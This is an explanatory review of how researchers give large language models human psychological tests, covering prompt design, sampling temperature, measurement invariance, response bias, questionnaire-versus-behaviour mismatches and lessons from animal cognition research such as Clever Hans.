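# Designing experiments for language models instead of borrowing human psychological tests

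## What happens when a language model takes a psychological test?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, after which it can answer questions, hold a conversation and write software. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving these models tests that psychologists wrote for people, such as personality questionnaires, reasoning puzzles and short stories followed by a question. Researchers use these tests because they already exist, come with decades of human results for comparison, and consist of text, which models can read and produce.

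In *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, Ong (2024) distinguishes three reasons researchers give language models psychological tests: to find out what a particular model can do or tends to do, to use a model as a theory of how people learn and think, and to use it as a stand-in for human respondents. The same answers can serve all three purposes, which causes some confusion. A model might imitate survey respondents very well and still have no stable character of its own, so good imitation doesn't show that a questionnaire has measured anything about the model.

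### One questionnaire item, from prompt to score

The Big Five Inventory is a 44-item questionnaire that scores people on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. One of its extraversion items is roughly "I am talkative". A person reads it and circles a number from 1 to 5. Getting a number from a language model takes more steps, and most of them require the experimenter to make a decision that never comes up with a human volunteer.

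A test item first has to be put in a prompt, which is all the text a model receives before it answers, including any instructions that the company running the model adds out of the user's sight. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) combined an instruction to answer in line with a short biography, the biography itself, a lead-in such as "Thinking about the statement", the item, and an explanation of the scale. One biography described someone who blogs about saltwater aquariums, has a peanut allergy and expects to own a ferret one day. They ran every item through all 1,250 combinations of 50 biographies, five lead-ins and five scale explanations, because their statistics needed answers that vary. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) kept the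 wording that human respondents had received. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but researchers testing a model have to decide who it will answer as, a decision that doesn't arise with human volunteers.

Both teams also presented each item in a separate prompt that included none of the others. An experimenter can choose to isolate items this way for a model, but not for a person, who will remember items 1 to 39 when answering item 40 even if told to forget them.

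Next, the model's tokenizer, a fixed procedure, splits the prompt into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. "Talkative" might be one token in one model and two, "talk" and "ative", in another. The experimenter can change how the text is split only by picking a different model, but does choose the answer labels. A scale from 1 to 5 uses different answer tokens than a scale from A to E, so the choice of labels may affect how talkative the model appears, though few psychologists would expect it to affect a person's talkativeness.

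From the tokens the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For the talkative item most of the probability should land on the five digits, with some left over for other openings, such as the first word of "As an AI, I don't...". Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability, the log probability, because an answer may run to several tokens. Its probability is then a product, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a prompt s and an answer made of tokens r₁ to rₙ:

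log P(answer | s) = log P(r₁ | s) + log P(r₂ | s, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | s, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, none of which is ever above zero, so longer answers tend to score lower. This is harmless when every answer is one digit, but when "agree" competes with "neither agree nor disagree", the experimenter has to decide whether to divide by the number of tokens. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) explains that research on language processing often uses log probability with the sign reversed, called surprisal. Human subjects provide nothing quite like a log probability. It shows how strongly the model leans towards each answer, including the answers it doesn't give, and the experimenter can read it without asking the model a question.

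To produce actual text, the software has to pick one token. It usually draws at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Here is what that does to an invented set of probabilities for the talkative item:

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
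| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1% | 3% | 12% | 77% | 7% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 15% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 34% | 19% | 3.3 |

At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, so the answer is always 4. The same model, given the same item and prompt, can have an average talkativeness score anywhere from 3.3 to 4, depending on the temperature the experimenter sets. People's answers also vary from one day to the next, but psychologists don't set how much they vary.

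To score the answers, Serapio-García and colleagues took whichever of the five options had the highest log probability. They could access these probabilities directly only for Google's PaLM models. For the rest, they used constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token except the permitted answers. Meyer and colleagues did the same with open models, whose weights anyone can download. For closed models, which companies run on their own machines, they let the model write freely and searched the reply for a number.

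Restricting a model's output to digits guarantees an answer, but it hides the cases where the model would have given none. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, allowed for missing answers. They gave seven questionnaires in English and Chinese to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a fixed number of retries, 13% of items still had no valid answer, ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rate was 25% on the extraversion items of one Big Five questionnaire, which are similar to "I am talkative". People skip items too, but a psychologist can't force them to answer as a researcher can with a model. Shao and colleagues treated the missing answers as data, which seems sensible, though the count alone can't show whether a missing answer is a refusal, a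 formatting slip or a sign that the item doesn't fit an AI.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

All of this depends on the type of model. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Given the talkative item, a base model continues the text in some plausible way, which might be a rating or another questionnaire item. Further training to follow requests turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind an ordinary chatbot.

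Serapio-García and colleagues gave each of their 18 models two different Big Five questionnaires. If both measure extraversion, the two extraversion scores should rise and fall together. The average correlation between matching scores was 0.00 for the base model Llama 2 70B, about 0.8 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, which is the same network after instruction tuning, and 0.90 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Shao and colleagues tested newer models, all of them deployed, and found that their answers were highly repeatable across five runs. There is therefore no general answer to what a language model scores on a questionnaire, and a base model may not have a usable score at all.

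Reasoning models are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which complicates the scoring described above. The rating now follows perhaps several hundred tokens of the model's own text, and the probability of "4" depends on which reasoning the model happened to write. An experimenter who reads the probabilities straight after the prompt is therefore not measuring how the model usually answers. Some systems also let the experimenter set how much the model reasons, whereas psychologists can't switch off deliberation in volunteers, even if they ask them to go with their first impression.

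Ong points out that a company may change its model between tests without keeping the older version available, so later researchers may be unable to test the same model.

### What the number should measure

The rating on the talkative item matters only as evidence of extraversion. Extraversion is a *construct*, a general trait or ability that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from something observable, such as test answers. Skill at arithmetic is another construct, and a sheet of three-digit multiplications is one way to measure it.

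*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists assess it with several kinds of evidence. Scores on an extraversion scale should agree with scores on other extraversion scales and much less with scores for agreeableness. They should also relate as expected to things outside the questionnaire, such as the tendency of extraverted people to report more positive emotion. The larger instruction-tuned models in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues did well on all of these. But the correlations run across the 1,250 prompt combinations within a single model. They show that answers given under an assigned biography are consistent with each other, which is weaker than showing that the model has a personality when nobody assigns it one.

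A test that has construct validity for people doesn't automatically have it for models. It would need measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both groups.

The talkative item is also a *self-report*, a subject's own description of how it behaves. A researcher could instead record a dinner party and count the subject's words. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for eight open language models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They scored each model twice, once by questionnaire and once from the log probabilities it assigned to realistic replies to everyday requests. Earlier human ratings had linked these replies to particular traits and values. Two Big Five questionnaires of different lengths ranked a model's traits in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The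 correlation between the longer questionnaire and the realistic replies was only 0.26. The gap remained when they divided by reply length. The replies came from a prepared list, so this isn't the same as watching a model in use, but it is much closer to that than a rating scale is.

Researchers usually check whether a score comes from something other than the construct by using a *control condition*, a version of the task built so that a rival explanation predicts a different result. Personality questionnaires include a simple one. An anxious person should rate "I worry about things" high and "I keep my cool" low, while a respondent who favors high numbers will rate both high. Of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, five, most of them small, gave the same number to all 300 items, whichever way the item pointed, so their answers don't show whether they are anxious or calm.

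The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between *competence* and *performance* famous in the 1960s. Competence is what a system can compute under ideal conditions, and performance is what it does on a given test, which is all the test records. A student who knows long multiplication may still get 347 × 86 wrong at the end of a long day. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to language models, which can look less capable than they are if the prompt leaves out a phrase asking for step-by-step working.

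### Where the practice came from

Some early researchers had to adapt psychological tests for language models. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) describes giving a 50-item Big Five test to BERT and GPT-2, which could not be relied on to follow instructions. The researchers therefore turned each item into a sentence to complete and recorded whichever answer, from "disagree" to "agree", the model gave the highest probability.

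Binz and Schulz (2022) set the pattern for reasoning tests in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They treated GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, as a laboratory participant. They set the temperature to 0 and gave it 12 classic problems. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely than the first, but many people pick it, and so did GPT-3. It got six of the 12 problems right, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make.

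Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 on 12 psychological problems, and its answers looked strikingly human. They then altered the problems. In Wason's card task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the subject has to say which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when the researchers listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. They concluded that the 12 problems couldn't show whether GPT-3 thinks like a person, partly because its training text had probably included famous experiments. They then turned to tasks that a program could generate afresh. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people.

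The review by Hagendorff and colleagues reports that later models mostly stopped making the human-like errors. It offers two possible explanations, that the models reason better or that the puzzles and their answers have leaked into the training data. Researchers can't tell which is right by rerunning the original puzzles.

Hagendorff and colleagues named the field machine psychology and proposed a research programme for it. They are wary of self-report, and think its results describe a model under one particular prompt. They want to import psychology's experimental tradition, in which a researcher predicts that a subject with ability X will show behaviour Y and a subject without it will show Z, then looks for controls that rule out other ways of producing Y. They also ask for new wording, many versions of each task, and more than one scoring method.

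Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist, had already proposed borrowing such methods from research on children in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023). Infants can't fill in questionnaires, so researchers have had to learn to infer what infants understand from how they behave. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), which adapted classic developmental experiments for Google's LaMDA model, identifies two useful practices from this research: using objects or situations the subject has never met, and adding control conditions to check whether simple association could explain the results. Novelty is much harder to guarantee with language models, because they receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than a child does, according to Frank's estimate in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023).

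Researchers who study animal minds, whose subjects can't answer questions, have long faced some of the same problems. Psychology and animal research together offer many tests and even more precautions, but these were developed for subjects that have bodies, remember the previous question and can't be run at temperature 0. Experimenters therefore need to work out which parts of a human test carry over to a language model and which must be rebuilt.

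## What goes wrong when a human test is given to a language model?

Psychologists chose the items in a personality questionnaire by studying how a particular group of people answered them. Without that work, a score would mean very little, even though the questionnaire looks like something anyone could answer, including a chatbot.

### How psychologists build a test

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a Big Five questionnaire to show how psychologists build a test. Psychologists start with something they want to describe, in this case how people differ in behaviour and preferences. They propose one or more constructs, here extraversion and the other four traits. Then they write items that people high in a trait should answer differently from people low in it. They write these items for a specific population, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

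Next they give the items to a sample of that population and run a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain why some answers rise and fall together. If people who rate "I am talkative" high also tend to rate "I am outgoing" high, one factor may explain both answers. Psychologists rewrite or drop items that are related to no factor or to several, then collect new answers and repeat the analysis. They usually check the final selection against answers they didn't use in the analysis, because some items will fit any one sample by chance.

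The simplest model behind this treats an answer as a straight-line function of the trait:

Xᵢ = aᵢ + lᵢ·ξ + eᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to item i, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the respondent's true level of the trait. Psychologists usually scale ξ to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the intercept aᵢ is the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait. The *factor loading* lᵢ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, such as a passing mood or a misread word.

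Suppose "I am talkative", answered on a 1-to-5 scale, has an intercept of 3.2 and a loading of 0.8. Someone one standard deviation above average in extraversion should answer about 4.0, and someone one standard deviation below average should answer about 2.4. "I am quiet" would have a negative loading, so psychologists reverse its score by subtracting the answer from 6, which turns a 4 into a 2.

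If the answers are standardised too, the square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. Sühr and colleagues give the example of an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation. When a June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times at temperature 1, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. None of the item's loadings on the five traits reached 0.3, the researchers' minimum for counting an item as a measure of a trait. They also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave each of them the same answer every time.

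The example shows what a changed loading looks like, but it's weak evidence about personality. The 470 people presumably differ in open-mindedness, while the 100 runs of one model differ mainly because tokens are chosen at random. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, forgetting each attempt, their answers might not form five clear factors either. Sühr and colleagues themselves call it disputable to treat one model as a population.

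### Measurement invariance

Before using a test on a new group, psychologists check for measurement invariance, which William Meredith defined in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of the answers, which gives the probability of each answer or a lower one. The vertical bar means "given", and g is the respondent's group. The equation holds if, once you know someone's level of the trait, also knowing their group doesn't help you predict their answer. For example, if one person from Boston and another from San Francisco are equally extraverted, they should be equally likely to rate "I am talkative" 4 or lower.

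A comparison between groups can fail in several ways. If San Franciscans rate themselves half a point higher on an item than equally extraverted Bostonians, the intercepts differ, and comparing averages would make San Franciscans look more extraverted than they are. If the item's loading on extraversion is 0.8 in Boston and 0.1 in San Francisco, the item hardly measures extraversion in San Francisco.

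Researchers look for such differences with *confirmatory factor analysis*. They specify in advance which items belong to which factor and check that this model fits the answers within each group. Then they require the groups to share the same loadings, then the same intercepts, and check whether the fit gets worse at each step. Equal loadings alone, known as metric invariance, are enough to compare how a trait relates to other things in the two groups. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal intercepts. The claim "This chatbot is more agreeable than most people" compares levels of a trait, so it requires both equal loadings and equal intercepts.

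### Wrong population, or wrong construct?

Sühr and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) argue that treating a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait is an "ontological error". They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of 0 that the robot has died.

Part of their argument is that psychologists estimated the intercepts and loadings from people, a population that doesn't include language models. The questionnaire will still produce a score, but the loadings behind it may be wrong for the model. In principle, researchers could fix this by recalibrating the test on a large sample of models and dropping the items that don't work.

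A mismatch of construct would be harder to repair, because if a trait such as neuroticism doesn't exist in language models, no choice of test items will measure it. The Big Five traits summarise differences between people, who have bodies and social lives, and models may differ in other ways. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety and trust might be meaningless for models, and that some traits that matter for models might be meaningless for people.

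The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. This can take a long time to establish. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and spent decades gathering evidence for it.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. The mismatch argument alone is not enough to justify that conclusion. A test calibrated on one population may also work in another, which is why psychologists check for invariance instead of ruling it out, and Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality. I think the argument does show convincingly that, for any test of a hidden trait, researchers who want to interpret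 a model's score must provide the evidence that the test works for models.

### Why a human-like average proves little

A common approach is to compare a model's average scores with people's. On a 1-to-5 scale, human averages for the Big Five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66 in the sample that Sühr and colleagues quote. Now take ten items, five of them reverse-scored, and a model that answers 4 to everything. Five items score 4 and the other five score 2:

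(5 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 3.0

The model's score falls within the human range even though its answers have nothing to do with the items. Answering 1 every time also gives a score of 3.0, and random answers average about the same.

Sühr and colleagues borrow a standard from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted experiments to put theories in "grave danger". Comparing averages can't refute the claim that a model has a personality, because an average close to people's makes the model seem human-like and a distant one makes its personality seem unusual. Scoring the ordinary and reversed items separately is a riskier test. In the example, the ordinary items put the model's trait at 4 and the reversed items put it at 2, so at least one of those scores must be wrong.

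### Agreement bias

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The paper's "agree bias" is a respondent's average score on the ordinary items minus their average on the reversed items, after reverse-scoring. It is 2 for the model that always answers 4, and should be about 0 for someone who answers consistently. The average was close to 0 among 1,015,342 people who had taken the questionnaire online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people.

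Those models are now old. Meyer and colleagues provide more recent evidence, since the 56 models they compared with 20,993 people include versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. They assume that each respondent has a trait level θ and a bias b towards high or low numbers. Before any reverse-scoring, on a 1-to-5 scale:

average answer to ordinary items = θ + b

average answer to reversed items = 6 − θ + b

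The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction, so the averages correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in bias. When the trait and the bias are independent and random noise is small, the share of the differences due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

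The name "agreement bias" is too narrow, because some models tended to choose low numbers. Sühr and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the bias might come from training on human ratings, if raters prefer models that agree with them. Meyer and colleagues doubt this, because such training should push every model in the same direction.

The 81–90% figure is a share, so it could be high partly because models hardly differ in the traits. Their estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale. The ten proprietary models, which were the most capable, had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. An even balance of ordinary and reversed items cancels the bias out of the total score. But on a questionnaire with few or no reversed items, ranking these 56 models by score will mostly rank them by bias.

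Bias can also make a test look reliable. Researchers often report *Cronbach's alpha*, which approaches 1 when the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together, and they usually accept values above 0.7. If some models favour high numbers and others low ones, a scale without reversed items will have a high alpha whatever its items are about. Meyer and colleagues checked 29 scales and tasks. Alpha for the models reached 0.85 to 0.96 on those with few or no reversed items, but turned negative on those with an even balance, where the items hardly correlated. The correlation between a scale's proportion of reversed items and its consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

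Replacing questionnaires with behavioural tasks doesn't remove the bias. Some of the 29 were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In those tasks, the equivalent of a reversed item is a problem where the risky lottery is labelled A instead of B, and a model that favours one label can look very willing to take risks.

### The missing five factors

In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a newer, 60-item Big Five questionnaire. To vary the answers, they assigned the models 100 short personas, such as a vegan who does yoga daily and works in marketing. In human data, the items for each trait load strongly on their own factor and weakly on the other four. None of the models' answers showed this pattern, whether the items came separately or in one conversation. The pattern was also absent when the researchers replaced the personas with a fixed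 first answer.

A confirmatory factor analysis measures the size of the failure. This table gives the comparative fit index, which shows how well the intended structure explains the answers. Researchers usually want an index of at least 0.95. The structure tested here divides each trait into three narrower ones, and the model figures come from the single-conversation version with personas.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | Comparative fit index |
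| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Llama 2 had a higher alpha than people but a much worse fit. Alpha is only meaningful if the structure fits, so alpha alone would have been misleading. People also fell short of 0.95 on fit, and came close only when the analysis included an extra factor for the tendency to agree. With that factor added, the calculation failed to reach a solution for any of the language models.

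This is good evidence that the questionnaire lacked measurement invariance for those three models under those prompts. It's less clear what would happen with current models, because the example in the 2026 paper still uses GPT-4 from June 2023. Also, a persona made of hobbies and a job may give a model little information for rating its anxiety.

### Whether scores match behaviour

A questionnaire with an odd factor structure could still be useful if it predicted what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this with 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used established human scales for sexism, racism and morality, and paired each with a task that people might really give a chatbot:

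- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities. The researchers checked whether white users got better-off neighbourhoods than Black users with otherwise identical profiles.
- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

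By the usual standards, the questionnaires looked fairly good. Most models changed their answers to reworded items no more than people did, although reversing the order of the answer options changed their answers much more. The scales also correlated with one another as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (0.47), and models that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37).

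However, the scores did not match the models' behaviour. The correlations between scales and tasks were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but give more unequal housing recommendations.

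Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt questionnaire items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. If so, the questionnaire measures how the model responds to an obvious test of prejudice.

The exact correlations are uncertain because the study used only one task per construct and compared only 16 models (one couldn't follow the task instructions). Word counts are also a narrow measure of sexism. Still, a company that used the sexism scale to choose a model for writing references could easily have chosen a worse one. The questionnaires also agreed with one another but failed to predict behaviour, so agreement between questionnaires isn't enough to show that they do.

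### The evidence for human tests

Serapio-García and colleagues anticipated this objection. They took the largest model they had tested from each of four families and prompted it to write social media posts. Each of the 2,250 prompts set a Big Five trait at one of nine levels. Separate software then estimated personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

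That is a strong result, but the same personality prompts produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely talkative will describe itself as talkative on the questionnaire and write talkative posts. The correlation shows that models follow such an instruction consistently in both formats, so a developer could reasonably use a questionnaire to check whether a chatbot has taken on an assigned character. As with the assigned biographies, the correlation does not show how the chatbot behaves without a character, which is closer to what Jung and colleagues tested.

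The two sides disagree less than they may seem to. Serapio-García and colleagues claim validity only for some models under specific prompts. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to validate an AI evaluation and test how well it predicts real behaviour. Sühr and colleagues also want researchers to do this kind of checking.

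*MindShift* (2025) found similar evidence with the MMPI, a long personality inventory. Prompts designed to raise or lower a trait moved the scores of large Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The MMPI's scales for detecting inconsistent answers also identified models whose results were unreliable. These checks seem worth using on language models even if the trait scores aren't.

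In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations to 248 people and ran it 500 times on each of four models. The items cover how useful and easy to use the recommendations are, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. Each run began with a random answer to a random item, and the model then answered the rest with its earlier answers in view.

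The newer models did better on most of the usual criteria. Alpha for the buying items rose from 0.85 in GPT-3.5 to 0.91 in GPT-4o, and from 0.41 in LLaMA-2 to 0.79 in LLaMA-3. Usefulness and ease of use together explained 18% of the variation in GPT-3.5's buying intentions and 44% in GPT-4o's, compared with 60% in people's.

All 13 items are positively worded, though, and Meyer and colleagues found that bias inflates alpha in that situation. The random first answer may make this worse, because a model that sees a 7 may keep giving high numbers. Bias can't be the whole explanation, since the answers correlated more strongly within each topic than between topics, so the models were distinguishing usefulness from ease of use.

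Another result is harder to reconcile with the claim that models reproduce human psychology. For people, ease of use had much more weight in buying intentions than usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22). For all four models, usefulness had more weight than ease of use (0.46 against 0.30 for GPT-4o). Li and colleagues count this as agreement with people because all the weights are positive and statistically significant. That is a weak standard, since a company relying on GPT-4o's answers would have focused on usefulness when ease of use mattered more to buyers.

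### When the question is how models compare with people

Some researchers use human tasks to compare models with people, and much of the criticism above doesn't apply to that use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework for judging how close AI systems are to human abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

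The framework covers what a system can do but not how it does it. The claim that a system did better than 80% of adults on these tasks doesn't require measurement invariance, because it can be true even if the system and the adults solved them in completely different ways. The claim that the system has a better memory than 80% of adults does require something like it, because the tasks would have to reflect memory in both. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the sources of uncertainty. They also think that some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to AI systems, and that AI systems will probably have processes that people lack. This is close to what Sühr and colleagues call construct mismatch.

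*CogGym* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) measures how closely models' answers resemble people's. It contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly on common-sense reasoning. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer. Each experiment is defined in one file, which generates both the web page for human participants and the prompt for the model, so the two versions match closely.

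The researchers ran 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times on each trial, and compared their average answers with people's using R², the square of the correlation. The best models reached 0.59 on text experiments, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but they improved much more slowly on this measure than in mathematics and coding.

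These numbers are a good measure of how closely a model's answers resemble people's. By this measure, even the best models are still poor substitutes for human participants on many of these tasks. A low R² doesn't mean that a model reasons badly, since there may be no right answer. R² also ignores constant differences. A model whose blame ratings were all ten points higher than people's could still have an R² of 1, so Wu and colleagues separately compare the full spread of answers.

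### Benchmarks as rankings

A test can also be useful without measuring any trait. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks, the standard problem sets developers use to compare models, because their rankings of models often stay similar on new data. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers rebuilt the test sets of two popular benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed a lot, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

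Sühr and colleagues agree that such rankings are valuable, but object to describing a benchmark score as a measurement of general intelligence. MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight. A developer could raise the score by training a model on law, but it would be absurd to say this had increased the model's general intelligence.

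Rankings can also be unreliable. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that they are stable only among models trained on the same data, and cases in which performance on the original and new test sets was unrelated or inversely related. Comparisons between models and people are even less reliable, because people haven't had the same training. A model that beats most lawyers on a bar exam may do worse than they do at other legal work.

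## What can research on animal minds teach?

Comparative psychologists study how animals perceive, learn and reason. They developed many of their methods after embarrassing mistakes, the best known of which involved a horse.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German horse named Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, said or wrote out a sum, Hans would tap the answer. Mitchell (2026) recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that Hans also seemed to read clocks, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Some people suspected that von Osten was signalling to him. But Hans could answer when von Osten was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

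The psychologist Oskar Pfungst instead compared two conditions in most of his experiments, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which the questioner didn't (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013). The second condition was tricky to arrange for sums, because anyone who asks for 7 plus 5 knows that it's 12. In Pfungst's solution, quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020), von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear that the other man couldn't hear. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right. The men repeated each sum immediately with the total known to both, which ruled out hard sums or a tired horse as the reason for the wrong answers.

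Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans tapped until the questioner's expression changed slightly. The questioners didn't know they were giving this cue, and Pfungst kept giving it even when he tried not to.

Testing Hans without his owner was a reasonable control for fraud, but it couldn't reveal the real cause, because every other questioner who knew the answer gave the horse the same cue.

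### Other ways to get the right answer

A subject can also succeed in an unexpected way without any help from the experimenter. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a sample picture, waited briefly and had to pick it out from several choices to earn food. They were right more than 90% of the time. A person would probably use the single rule of picking whatever matches the sample. Further tests showed that the chimpanzees had instead learned 17 separate rules, each of the form "when you see this, choose that".

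The matching rule and the 17 rules give the same score on familiar pictures, but only the matching rule works on a new one. An experimenter who never shows a new picture can't tell which method the chimpanzee is using.

How an animal solves a task can also depend on its training. In a 2008 experiment on a similar task, pigeons trained on 24 pictures memorised the answers, while pigeons trained on as many as 768 switched to a general rule.

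Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace had to rule out several such shortcuts when they studied whether macaque monkeys can judge how many items are in a picture. Suppose a monkey has to tell two dots from four. If every dot covers 1 square centimetre, the four dots cover twice the area of the two, so the monkey could succeed by comparing areas. If the experimenter instead gives both pictures a total dot area of 4 square centimetres, the two dots cover 2 square centimetres each and the four dots cover 1 each, so the monkey could use dot size. Varying the sizes at random removes that clue too. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of pictures, each designed to block a way of doing the task without number.

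### When the test is at fault

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an animal lacks an ability because it failed a bad test. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of object permanence, the ability to keep track of an object that is out of sight. In one standard test, an experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container to a place the dog can't see, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and early researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence.

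Later researchers found that the container was distracting the dogs, which followed it instead of the treat. Results from several other tasks now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

Voudouris and colleagues warn researchers against crediting AI systems with too much ability or too little. Some image-recognition networks seemed to recognise objects as people do, but their accuracy collapsed when researchers made changes to the images too small for a person to see. Language models that failed at arithmetic with long numbers sometimes did much better when researchers changed how the tokenizer grouped the digits, so the failures had made the models look less capable than they were.

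A control against one error can cause the other. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while a second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When the team made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the infants tended to prefer the hinderer, and when it bounced in both scenes they had no preference. In 2015 the original study's first author reported experiments suggesting that the new puppet shows differed in small ways that may have stopped infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. If so, the second team had made the task harder as well as changing when the climber bounced. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories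 found no significant preference for the helper.

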